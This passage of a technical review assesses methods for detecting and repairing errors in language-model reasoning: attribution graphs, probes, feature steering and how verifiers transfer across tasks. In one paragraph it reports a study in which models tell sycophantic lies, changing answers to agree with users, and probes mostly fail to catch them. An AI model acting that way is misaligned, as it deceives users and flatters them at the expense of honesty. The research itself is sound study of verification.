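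The comparison also leaves out PRMs and language-model judges. Zhao and colleagues present CRV as a research tool and weren't trying to beat a PRM, but readers need these baselines to judge whether graphs are the best way to detect errors. Llama 3.3 70B's results on the GSM8K part of *ProcessBench* suggest that a good text verifier would beat CRV on word problems, although those solutions came from other models and had human labels. Testing this on CRV's own GSM8K steps would require new labels, because Llama 3.3 70B produced the existing ones.

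### The same method on computer code

No independent group seems to have published a replication of CRV. The closest follow-up is CodeCircuit, by He and colleagues, which shares an author with CRV. It treats each line of a program as a step. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, wrote solutions to the short Python tasks in MBPP and to Java and C++ versions of them. GPT-4o then labeled each line.

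| Language | Labeled lines | Share wrong | CodeCircuit AUROC | Best baseline AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,447 | 18.4% | 0.799 | 0.514 (entropy) |
| Java | 3,126 | 38.3% | 0.681 | 0.575 (energy) |
| C++ | 3,423 | 33.2% | 0.722 | 0.591 (CoE-R) |

Errors are much more common here than in CRV's data, so rare errors can't explain the baselines' weak results. However, He et al. compared a classifier trained on labeled lines only with fixed formulas. They didn't include a trained verifier or a trained probe.

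The labels are another problem. GPT-4o was instructed to label a line wrong if it violates the task's requirements, and to label every later line wrong too. If a ten-line program goes wrong at line 6, lines 6 to 10 are all labeled wrong, even if some of the later ones are fine. Line number alone therefore separates right from wrong lines perfectly within such a program, though it would do less well across programs because they go wrong at different points.

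CodeCircuit can probably infer a line's position in the program, because its inputs include the total number of active features, which grows with the text. This might explain why its AUROC on Python rose from about 0.80 to nearly 0.92 as programs grew from 10 to 30 lines. The CodeCircuit paper attributes the rise to richer internal activations in longer programs. A baseline that used only the line number would help distinguish the two explanations.

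### Graphs built from attention

Other researchers build graphs from attention, which CRV's attribution graphs hold fixed. The nodes are tokens, and the edges are the attention weights between them. Such a graph needs no transcoders. (It also differs from the graph in *LCoT-GV* (2026), whose nodes are written steps and whose edges are the logical relations between them.)

*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) measures whether tokens that attend strongly to each other, called linked tokens here, have similar hidden states. One measure, the high-frequency energy ratio (HFER), is the share of the hidden states' total squared size that comes from rapid changes between linked tokens. Suppose two linked tokens have the one-number hidden states 3 and 1. These split into a common part, (2, 2), and a difference, (1, −1). The squared entries add up to 8 for the common part and 2 for the difference, so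 HFER is 2/(8 + 2) = 0.2. If both hidden states were 2, HFER would be 0.

Noël used a threshold on one such measure to classify whole mathematical proofs as valid or invalid, with 83% to 86% accuracy across seven models. But in the initial data, people wrote all 154 valid proofs and models wrote all 300 invalid ones, so the measure could have detected who wrote a proof rather than whether it was valid. Noël later relabeled some model-written proofs as valid because a proof checker had rejected them only for technical reasons.

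Two controls suggest that authorship explains part of the result. Deleting steps from 40 human proofs or substituting incorrect lemmas raised the average HFER from 0.331 to 0.378, a Cohen's d of 1.10. Among 32 model-written proofs, half of them valid, one measure differed between valid and invalid proofs with a d of 1.30, but the others showed no significant difference. Both effects are smaller than those in the main data, where d was at least 2.09 for every model and as high as 3.30. The measures therefore seem to contain some information about validity, but less than the main results imply. Noël also reports that HFER reached 98% of the AUROC of trained probes without using labels, so the probes did slightly better.

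Kim, Lutzeyer and Guo (2026), in *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning*, come closest to isolating what a graph adds. They took four step verifiers and added the curvature of the attention graph to each one's inputs. For an edge with attention a, let w = −log a. The edge's curvature is

F = 2 − √w × Σ (1/√w′)

where the sum covers the edges that enter the edge's source token and those that leave its target token. If an edge has one neighbor on each side and all three have an attention of 0.5, the curvature is 0. If the middle edge weakens to 0.1, the curvature falls to about −1.6. A low value can therefore indicate a weak link between stronger ones, although it also depends on the number of neighbors.

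Kim and colleagues tested how well the verifiers found the first wrong step in *ProcessBench* solutions by seven models with up to 8 billion parameters. They kept all solutions to the same problem in the same data split and repeated the test with ten random seeds. As controls, they also tested simpler attention measurements in place of curvature. The table gives the benchmark's F1 score.

| Verifier | Original inputs | With attention weights | With attention statistics | With curvature |
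|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on measures like Noël's | 0.326 | 0.317 | 0.330 | 0.347 |
| Linear probe | 0.183 | 0.187 | 0.185 | 0.191 |
| MLP probe | 0.299 | 0.303 | 0.302 | 0.304 |
| ReProbe | 0.293 | 0.307 | 0.310 | 0.347 |

Curvature improved all four averages by 0.005 to 0.054, though the MLP probe's gain could be due to chance. The gains over the better of the two simpler controls were smaller, at 0.037 for ReProbe and less than 0.02 for the others. Kim and colleagues tested significance only against the original inputs, so it isn't certain that curvature beats simpler measurements of attention.

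ReProbe with curvature did no better than the first verifier, although it also received the hidden state of every token in the step. Hidden states may have added little because each verifier had few training examples, drawn from one model's solutions to one subset of the benchmark. All these scores are well below the 0.58 that Llama 3.3 70B reached on the full benchmark by reading the text.

### An experiment to isolate the graph

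The design that Kim and colleagues used would also work for CRV. A researcher could train the same type of classifier on the same steps several times, adding one kind of information each time.

| Stage | Inputs added | What an improvement would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Text length, step position, token probability and entropy | The value of the cheapest signals |
| 2 | Scores from a well-trained probe and a PRM | The value of hidden states and a careful reading of the text |
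| 3 | Transcoder activations, without edges | The value of features |
| 4 | Influence scores and topology | The value of the graph |

The researcher should split the data by problem, use several random seeds, and have people label the GSM8K steps. Wrong steps should be compared with right ones at the same position in the text, so that length doesn't count as evidence of an error. As another control, the researcher could rewire the edges at random while keeping every node's activation. If the classifier did equally well on the rewired graphs, the paths in the original graphs wouldn't matter for detection.

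Zhao and colleagues have released their data and transcoders. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, the circuit-tracer software now supports those transcoders directly.

The experiment would have to detect small effects. Removing topology from CRV lowered its arithmetic AUROC by 0.016, but a single AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.02 when the test set contains about 370 errors. Comparing verifiers on the same steps reduces the noise, but a test with several thousand errors would be safer. Researchers could generate as many arithmetic expressions as they need to get that many errors. Because AUROC doesn't depend on the proportion of errors, they could build graphs for all the wrong steps and only a sample of the right ones.

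## Do internal signals explain why a step went wrong?

CRV was meant to show why reasoning fails, which a detection score can't do. Researchers who say that an internal signal explains an error may be making any of three claims:

- The signal predicts the error, because it differs between right and wrong steps.
- The signal describes the faulty computation, because it is part of what produced the wrong token.
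- Changing the signal changes the outcome.

Evidence for one claim may not support the others. Suppose that in attempt A at the pen problem, the model writes 48 − 15 = 31 because it retrieved 17 instead of 15. A feature that responds to long questions might predict the error without contributing to it. A feature that represents the number 17 would describe the faulty computation. A developer could also fix the step by raising the logit for "33", but that wouldn't explain why it went wrong.

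### Repairs guided by attribution graphs

Zhao and colleagues support the third claim with two repairs to the arithmetic of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9 to get 14, but then multiplied 14 by the first 7 before adding the last 7, which gave 105 instead of 147. CRV flagged the multiplication, and the step's graph contained a highly active last-layer feature (number 91814) associated with multiplication. When the researchers reran the model to that point and held the feature at zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 × 21 = 147.

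The other repair corrected an error in evaluating −(5 + (4 × 9)). The model correctly reached 41 but then applied the leading minus sign incorrectly, writing −1 − 41 = −42. When the researchers amplified a multiplication feature just before this step, the model wrote −1 × 41 = −41.

CRV's classifier only narrowed the search for these features. Its inputs are summary statistics, so people had to choose a feature and interpret it. The repairs also don't show that the statistics themselves, such as the graph's density, contribute to errors.

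The first repair reveals little about why the model multiplied too early. A last-layer feature has no later layers to act on, so it can affect only the choice of the next token. The original and repaired solutions first differ at a single word, which is "Multiply" in the original and "Add" in the repaired one. Holding the feature at zero may have had the same effect as banning the word "Multiply" at that point, after which the model continued correctly. The repair doesn't show what activated the feature earlier in the computation.

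He et al. report a similar repair in code by Gemma 2 2B. The model was writing a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range between two positions, low and high. To handle a midpoint value that was too large, the model wrote "high = mid" instead of "high = mid - 1". This code would loop forever when searching the one-item list [5] for 3, because low, high and mid would all stay at 0. The researchers traced the error to a feature in the middle layers, which they interpret as a "greedy matching" heuristic. Setting this feature to zero made the model write the correct line.

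These cases show that editing one feature can redirect a solution, but not how often such edits work. Neither team reports a success rate over many flagged steps, although CRV's arithmetic data contain nearly 1,900 wrong steps. The teams also don't count how many correct steps the same edits would damage. Holding a multiplication feature at zero could easily ruin a step where the model should multiply.

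The repairs also lack matched control features, which matter because almost any disturbance may change a close decision. For example, *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) examines word problems that a model got wrong because of an irrelevant clause. Amplifying the attention heads (the separate units of an attention block) that opposed a token from the wrong plan fixed about half of the failures, but amplifying the heads that favored that token also fixed a third.

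Many feature edits also fail. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes an attempt to make a model name a different painter by suppressing 88 features and amplifying 195. The intended painter's first name, "Pablo", reached only rank 1,382 among the possible next tokens. That test concerned factual recall, but failures like this are why a few successful repairs can't establish how well a method works.

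### A controlled test on sign errors

In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) test edits meant to correct wrong steps, and report the edits' success rate, the controls and a count of the damage the edits caused. They collected solutions in which a wrong plus or minus sign spoiled otherwise correct mathematics. For example, Qwen2.5-72B gave 323 instead of 83 as the determinant of a 4 × 4 matrix because it wrote one minus sign instead of a plus. They used 1,000 right and wrong solutions to choose what to edit and recorded their predictions, then tested the edits on 2,253 new solutions by five models, covering determinants and integration by parts.

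The edit subtracts from the hidden state a direction that favors minus over plus. On Llama 3.3 70B, it changed the sign in 13 of 14 new integration errors where the model had wrongly written a minus. Success rates for Qwen, Gemma and Mistral-Small ranged from 24% to 70%, depending on model and task. Subtracting random directions, or making the edit at other layers, had no comparable effect.

The same edit also turned correct minus signs into plus signs. On Llama, it left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, but on Mistral-Small it damaged correct answers of both kinds. The direction therefore represents "minus" rather than "error", so a developer would need to know that a sign was wrong before using the edit to fix it.

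Agarwal and colleagues also describe how some of the errors arise. In Qwen2.5-72B, layers 75 and 78 push the output toward a minus sign, whether or not that sign is correct. Layer 77 normally counteracts them when the correct sign is a plus, and the model makes a mistake when this effect is too weak. This is closer to an explanation than the CRV repairs are, because it describes a mechanism that operates in both right and wrong solutions.

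The edit changed almost nothing in Phi-4, although that model settles on the sign at a similar depth. About 15 of its layers contribute to the sign, and the chosen sign's lead over the alternative is several times larger than in the other models. A failed edit therefore doesn't prove that researchers targeted the wrong part of the model. The successful edits don't show that the model would go on to finish the problem correctly, because the researchers replayed each written solution and measured only the sign token.

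### Editing a general sign of error

Yuan and colleagues instead tried to repair reasoning with the direction that their correctness probe had learned. They edited the hidden state h during generation:

h′ = h − α(h · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the edit. A higher h · ŵ means a higher error score.

| Accuracy with α of | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
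|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 56% | 55% | 55% | 56% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 60% | 61% | 62% | 60% | 64% |

The largest changes, −6 and +4 points, both came at the greatest strength. The formula may partly explain the weak results. It multiplies the component of h along ŵ by 1 − α, so α = 2 reverses the component's sign. A component of 2 becomes −2, as intended, but a component of −2 becomes 2, which moves a hidden state that looked correct toward the error side. Subtracting a fixed amount would have moved every hidden state in the same direction.

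They also asked the models to revise their answers. For both models, revising every answer lowered accuracy by three points, and revising only the wrong ones raised it by one point. This tests how well the models correct themselves. It doesn't test whether the signal causes errors, because a probe can only be used to choose when to request a revision. The small gain, even with perfect detection of wrong answers, may also depend on the task. *Playing Psychic* (2026) describes retries on coding problems, made only when an answer was wrong and its text had suspicious features. The retries fixed many failures on the simplest problems but far fewer on problems that combined several operations.

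The last test used problems that a model solved on only some attempts. Yuan and colleagues either replaced the hidden states in a new attempt with those from a correct one or blended the two. For comparison, they also subtracted the error direction.

| Edit | Accuracy, 3B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 33% |
| Replace with states from the correct attempt | 35% | 33% |
| Blend, 30% from the correct attempt | 52% | 20% |
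| Blend, 50% from the correct attempt | 0% | 7% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 0.5 | 65% | 47% |
| Subtract error direction, α = 2 | 61% | 47% |

They conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but the collapse in accuracy to 0% is weak evidence for this. Two attempts at a problem rarely have the same words in the same places, so blending their hidden states may average the state for "48" with the one for "pens". The model may be unable to use the result, whether or not the error signal is causal. The half-and-half blend did more damage than full replacement, which fits this explanation. Blending two correct attempts would be a useful control. If accuracy also collapsed, the damage would have nothing to do with correctness.

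The paper describes all its interventions as failures, although subtracting the error direction raised the 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. That increase isn't strong evidence of success, because the 7B percentages are consistent with a test on only 15 problems, in which case the model would have gone from five correct answers to seven.

### Better-controlled attempts to steer toward correctness

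Other 2026 studies found that a signal can predict errors without being useful for correcting them. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a small model from scratch to solve number puzzles. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, for example, it can compute 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75 = 425. A wrong move can make the target unreachable without backtracking, and a program can check exactly whether a solution is still reachable after each move.

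By the end of a trace, probes predicted the final answer's correctness with an AUROC of about 0.94. The researchers then added vectors to the model's activations as it solved new puzzles. They built the vectors from probe weights, from the average difference between correct and incorrect traces, and by directly optimizing for correct answers. When they edited attention heads, the best settings fixed 5 of 256 puzzles, but one of these settings broke three others and another broke four. The edits changed how long the traces were and how often the model backtracked, so they were strong enough to affect its behavior.

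Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from others with a modest AUROC of 0.67. Across 29 ways of steering the model, accuracy on 1,273 questions hardly changed. The same code did change how often the model refused requests, so the lack of effect on accuracy probably wasn't due to a programming mistake.

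Liu also removed the failure signal from the hidden states, so that a linear probe could no longer read it. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect, so "diagnostic, not causal" is too simple a description of the signal. The signal seems to overlap with information the model needs to answer the questions.

Sparse features aren't necessarily better targets for editing. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) edited single features that predicted when two small Gemma models would answer multiple-choice questions incorrectly. Editing features in the question or the answer options corrected 0.189% of wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for random features. Over about 41,000 tests, the edits fixed 35 answers and broke 36. The models answered without writing reasoning, so the results may not apply directly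 to traces.

### Do the results conflict?

The successful edits mostly changed something tied to a particular operation, such as a multiplication feature or a minus direction, so their effects were predictable. The unsuccessful edits mostly used a single direction learned from many errors, but different errors need different corrections. Zhao and colleagues had to suppress multiplication in one case and amplify it in the other, which a single direction can't do.

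Some errors may also come from a computation that is too weak or missing, which leaves no faulty feature to suppress. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026) gives some support for this in an experiment on 13 models. While the models read an arithmetic problem with its sign flipped, the researchers overwrote the activity of certain units with the values those units had on the original problem. This shifted the models' preference back toward the original answer most strongly on problems they normally got right. On problems the models got wrong, these units may not have performed their usual computation.

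The results are therefore compatible, but they don't show how often editing an operation would repair ordinary reasoning errors. The sign errors were a favorable case because the researchers knew which token was wrong and there was only one alternative. Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of edit on the same errors. For a fair comparison, researchers would separately edit an operation feature, the probe's direction and a random feature in each of several hundred flagged steps. They would then make the same edits on correct steps and count how many go wrong.

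### Tracing the features behind a probe

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) combines probes with graphs. Its method, concept-targeted attribution, builds an attribution graph for a probe's score instead of the next token's logit. The score is θ · x, where θ is the probe's direction and x is the hidden state. The graph can therefore show which features made the probe respond to a particular text.

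They compared this graph, built for a probe that detects toxic language in Gemma 2 2B, with an ordinary next-token graph. Removing the features that appeared only in the probe's graph lowered the average probe score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing those that appeared only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but lowered the score only to 101.8. The method itself produces part of this contrast, because features that strongly affect both targets appear in both graphs and so were not removed. The contrast was also less clear for a truthfulness probe, where removing the features found only in the probe's graph changed the next token in 25% of cases.

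If correctness probes behave like the toxicity probe, they may rely largely on features that don't affect what the model writes next, which could explain why steering with them does so little. However, Palit and colleagues didn't test a correctness probe. Their "reasoning" probe distinguishes questions that require several facts from those that require one.

The method might still show whether a correctness probe's score depends on features for the calculation itself or on signs of a long or difficult problem. It has already identified one feature that appeared in the graphs for 71 of the multi-fact questions and none of the single-fact ones. This feature responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may detect how a question is worded rather than the reasoning needed to answer it.

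### What a developer can learn about one failed step

Some causal tests don't need access to a model's internals. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step of a failed attempt and checks whether the outcome changes. It tries three replacements for each candidate step. The method can run the resulting code in coding tasks, but it predicts the outcome for word problems. In attempt A, replacing step 2 with 48 − 15 = 33 and letting the model continue would test whether that step caused the wrong final answer.

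The table shows what each method could add in this case.

| Method | What it could show about "48 − 15 = 31" | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities or a PRM score | The step is suspicious | What is wrong with it |
| Written critique | The result should be 33 | How the model arrived at 31 |
| Replacing the step | The error led to the wrong final answer | How the model arrived at 31 |
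| Probe | The hidden state resembles those of earlier failures | What the resemblance consists of |
| Concept-targeted attribution | Which features raised the probe's score | Whether they contributed to "31" |
| Attribution graph at the equals sign | Which features seem to have favored "31" | Whether the original model relied on them |
| Feature edits with controls | Whether changing a feature changes "31" | Why the feature was active |

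On its own, CRV only provides a score, as a probe does. To learn more, a person has to examine the graph and test a hypothesis. For instance, a developer who finds a feature for the number 17 in the graph might suspect that the model retrieved the wrong number. The developer could suppress that feature and see whether the model writes 33, then suppress equally active features for comparison, and also suppress the "17" feature in correct subtractions. If only suppressing the "17" feature fixes the step, and doing so leaves the correct subtractions intact, the model probably did retrieve the wrong number. The graph still wouldn't show why, because attribution graphs treat attention as fixed.

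## Do verifiers work on tasks they were not trained on?

Developers rarely have labeled errors for every task that users bring to a model, so a verifier often has to score reasoning unlike its training data. The new data can differ in several ways:

- The problems come from another dataset in the same subject, such as MATH instead of GSM8K.
- The subject changes, for example from mathematics to law.
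- The problems are harder.
- The prompt has a different format, with other instructions, layout or answer options.
- Another model wrote the traces.

Tests on new tasks usually change several things at once. For example, moving from GSM8K to OlympiadBench changes both the dataset and the difficulty, so either or both could explain a drop in performance.

On a new task, a verifier can get worse at ranking right steps above wrong ones, which lowers AUROC. Or its ranking can stay as good while its scores shift up or down, so that a threshold chosen on the old task flags too many or too few steps.

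### Text verifiers

A process reward model (PRM) starts with two advantages on new tasks. Developers usually build it from a language model already trained on text about most subjects, and its input is text, which has the same form regardless of task or author.

PRMs trained on mathematics do well in subjects that need similar calculations. Lightman and colleagues tested theirs on more than 200 recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics. It picked a correct solution for 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. It also scored highest in chemistry and physics separately. *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (2025) reports that PRMs trained on mathematics did about as well on programming problems as PRMs trained for code.

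Verifiers trained on mathematics do less well on law. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used PRM scores to weight the votes among several answers to multiple-choice questions. On law questions, a PRM that Qwen trained on mathematics improved on an ordinary majority vote by only 1.3%, while a PRM trained on synthetic reasoning from many subjects improved on it by 7.9%. Legal arguments often fail because they apply the wrong rule, and solutions to equations contain few such errors for a PRM to learn from.

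The new PRM's training data included law, so its result shows that one PRM can work on many subjects if it is trained on examples from each, but not how it would do on a subject missing from its training data. The same distinction matters for probes and graphs.

Results on harder problems are mixed. On *ProcessBench*, which includes two harder sets of problems, a PRM trained only on human labels for MATH problems scored higher overall than PRMs trained on more data with automatic labels. But Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM scored less than half as high on *Hard2Verify* as on ProcessBench, although Hard2Verify's stricter standard of proof may explain part of the drop.

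A PRM can score solutions written by another model. Li and Zhu used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on solutions by the newer Qwen3 models without retraining it, and it still beat their own probe on the harder benchmarks. General-purpose judges need no training on the task at all. Their accuracy depends mostly on whether they understand the problem well enough to spot the mistake.

### Probes on mathematics and logic

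Zhang and colleagues tested whether probes that recognize correct intermediate answers also work on other datasets. The table gives AUROCs for R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

| Probe trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

Probes trained on GSM8K and MATH score nearly the same as each other on both datasets. On AIME, they score lower than the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME problems, but these differences are imprecise because the AIME test set has only about 40 correct answers.

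Transfer looks worse from mathematics to logic than from logic to mathematics. On the KnowLogic puzzles, the GSM8K probe scores 0.56 and the MATH probe scores 0.63, while the KnowLogic probe scores at least 0.74 on all three mathematics datasets. But the KnowLogic probe also scores lower on KnowLogic than on mathematics, so KnowLogic seems to be a hard test for any probe. The GSM8K probe keeps about a third of the advantage over chance that training on KnowLogic gives, and the MATH probe keeps about three quarters.

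These AUROCs pool answers to different problems, so the probes may partly be detecting how hard a problem is when they transfer to new tasks. Nobody has published a transfer test of these probes that only compares answers to the same problem.

Calibration transferred less well than ranking. On AIME, the expected calibration error was between 0.25 and 0.31 for probes trained on the other datasets, compared with 0.10 for a probe trained on AIME. A likely reason is that only about 12% of the answers in the AIME test were right, a far smaller share than in any of the other training sets. Because the probes' ranking is still useful, a developer could correct their calibration with a few labeled AIME answers.

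Most of the other models gave similar results. In five of the six models, the MATH probe had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.89 on GSM8K. In QwQ-32B, it had only 0.55, and the paper doesn't explain why. The paper also lists identical in-domain AUROCs for all six models, probably because of a copying error, so the losses it reports for the other five models are unreliable.

### Choosing among attempts at harder problems

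Li and Zhu gave HSRM, the probe that ranks attempts at the same problem, a harder transfer test. They trained it on attempts at GSM8K or MATH-500 problems, then used it to choose among eight attempts at each of 523 OlympiadBench problems. It beat the text verifier EORM, trained on the same dataset, for all four sizes of Qwen3, and came close to Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM. Li and Zhu conclude that hidden states contain signals that transfer across areas of mathematics.

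However, this test is hard to fail. Even when Li and Zhu trained HSRM on OlympiadBench, it chose a correct solution only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points more often than the best simple rule, such as choosing the response with the highest total log-probability. A transferred probe could therefore come close to the version trained on OlympiadBench even if it had learned little more than such a rule. Within-problem AUROC would show more clearly how much of the ranking ability transfers, but Li and Zhu report only best-of-8 accuracy for this transfer.

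HSRM also worked on three Llama models, which Li and Zhu call cross-family generalization. They trained a new probe for each Llama model, so the method transferred to another model family but no trained probe did. A trained HSRM usually can't accept another model's hidden states because their sizes usually differ. For example, Qwen3-1.7B represents each token with 2,048 numbers and Qwen3-8B with 4,096.

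A developer could get around this by running the model the probe was trained on over the other model's text and probing the resulting hidden states. The probe would then be an output-based verifier, since it would need only the other model's text. But a model's hidden states may look different when it reads another model's mistakes than when it makes its own.

### Evidence from factual questions

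Researchers have studied probe transfer more deeply for factual questions than for reasoning. The four studies below mostly concern short answers or single statements, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning traces, where errors can have different causes. A model that names the wrong capital may never have learned the right one, while a model that writes 48 − 15 = 31 can usually subtract.

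Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained linear probes to predict whether a model's own answer was right. They used five datasets of factual or reading questions and two of word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. Probes trained on one of the general-knowledge datasets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA) worked on the other two, but performance dropped a lot for most other pairs of datasets. Probes trained on six datasets also did clearly worse on the seventh than probes trained on the seventh itself. A more complex network, which routed each answer to some of 16 small probes, did no better.

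In the same study, Azizian and colleagues wanted a probe to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on a dataset it wasn't trained on. With the default threshold, it accepted 34% on average and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method they tried lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of the right answers.

*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result. They first trained probes only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested them on science questions (SciQ), commonsense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER). They then trained on three datasets at a time and tested on one they had left out. The table gives the average AUROC over the three test sets for six of their eight models.

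| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Trained on three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Qwen2-7B's score of 0.905 is impressive because it is as high as its probe scored on TruthfulQA after training on that dataset. GPT-2 hardly improved, but the reason is unclear because it is both much smaller than the other models and the only one in the table without instruction training.

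Mistral-7B's AUROC of 0.394 is worse than chance, which is 0.5. In about 61 of 100 random pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the probe gave the wrong answer the better score. Reversing all the scores would raise the AUROC to 0.606, but a user would need labels from the new task to know that the scores should be reversed. With those labels, it might be better to train a new probe.

TruthfulQA may be an especially bad dataset to train on alone. Its wrong answers are often common beliefs, so a probe could learn to score familiar claims as wrong. On ordinary science questions, the familiar claim is usually right, so the probe would rank wrong answers above right ones. Some of the improvement from joint training may come from replacing an unusual dataset with more typical ones. Researchers could separate this effect from that of combining datasets by training on SciQ alone and testing on CommonsenseQA.

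The gains also varied between test sets. For Llama-3.2-3B, joint training added 24 points on SciQ and 23 on CommonsenseQA but, judging by the reported averages, brought no improvement on FEVER.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, to distinguish true from false statements of five types: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one type worked well on the others. But these probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. They did equally badly when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

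In that last test, a true statement counts as the lie because it breaks the instruction. A probe trained on these reversed labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary types. It had apparently learned to detect whether a statement was true and to classify true statements as lies. A very low AUROC can therefore come from a strong signal that the training data paired with the wrong label.

Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on each. They left none out, so they didn't test the probe on an unfamiliar kind of lie.

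### Changing the model or the token

The factual studies also include tests of whether probes transfer between models, which the research on reasoning mostly lacks. Cho and colleagues applied a probe trained on GPT-2 to GPT-2 Medium and got an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2 Medium under the same conditions. Applying a GPT-2 Medium probe to GPT-2 gave 0.50. Transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B, with the hidden states converted to a common size, gave scores from 0.44 to 0.48. These results suggest that probes need retraining for each model.

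Further training of a model can also change how well its probes transfer. Probes for four of Ying and colleagues' statement types, trained the same way on each version of Llama 70B, detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 for the base version and 0.62 for the chat version. So a developer who updates a model should test the verifier again, even if the tasks haven't changed.

*Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a change of prompt format. They added the word "True" or "False" after a model's answer and trained a probe on the hidden state of that word. When they applied the probe at the end of the answer instead, with no word added, it still had an AUROC of 0.70 on Gemma 2 2B but did no better than chance on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B. If a change of one token can have this effect, probes for reasoning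 probably need tests with other instructions and layouts too.

### CRV across three tasks

CRV transferred poorly between tasks. Zhao and colleagues trained its classifier on each of their three datasets and tested it on the others. The last row gives the best baseline for each task.

| Trained on | Boolean | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
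| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
| No CRV (best baseline) | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

Only one of the six transfers to another task, from arithmetic to Boolean expressions, beat the best baseline. Its lead of 0.028 could be due to chance because the Boolean data contain so few errors. In the other five, a simple score computed from the model's logits did better.

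Two of the six AUROCs are below 0.5. The classifier trained on Boolean scored 0.444 on GSM8K. If the test used a fifth of the GSM8K data, with about 115 errors, that is about as low as guessing could plausibly produce, so the classifier may have ranked the steps backwards or its scores may have been uninformative. The classifier trained on GSM8K scored 0.458 on Boolean, which is well within the range of chance.

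Zhao and colleagues conclude that errors in different tasks leave different patterns in the graph. But the results don't line up well with the kind of computation involved. GSM8K solutions consist largely of arithmetic, so a classifier that recognized faulty arithmetic should transfer well from the arithmetic task to GSM8K. It scored only 0.570 there, while the Boolean classifier scored 0.696 on arithmetic. What the Boolean and arithmetic tasks share is their layout: both ask the model to simplify a bracketed expression one operation at a time. CRV may have learned patterns that go with this layout. (Another possibility is that most GSM8K errors are misreadings of the problem, which arithmetic training wouldn't help to detect.)

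The choice of classifier could also limit transfer. Gradient boosting compares each input with thresholds learned in training. Some of CRV's inputs, such as the total number of active features, grow with the length of the text. If every step in a new task comes after more text than any step in the training data, these inputs will always be above their thresholds and can't help separate right steps from wrong ones. Rescaling each input within each task might help and requires no labels.

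Training on all three datasets restored most of the performance. On GSM8K, the joint classifier's AUROC was less than half a point higher than that of the classifier trained on GSM8K alone, and its AUPR and FPR@95 were slightly worse. These results show no real sign that the synthetic tasks helped, although Zhao and colleagues suggest they may have. On Boolean expressions, the joint classifier was more than ten points worse than the one trained only on that task. Only about a tenth of the errors in the combined data are Boolean, so learning their patterns would have reduced the training loss only slightly.

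CRV hasn't been properly tested on problems harder than those it was trained on. Its lead in arithmetic held for expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators, but Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they kept the longer expressions out of the training data. Training it on expressions with 5 operators and testing it on expressions with 10 would be a simple test.

### Are CodeCircuit's error signatures universal?

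He et al. tested whether their graph-based code verifier transfers between programming languages. They conclude that errors have "universal" structural signatures that don't depend on a language's syntax, but the AUROCs are much lower than this conclusion suggests.

| Tested on | Trained on the same language | Trained on another language | Best baseline |
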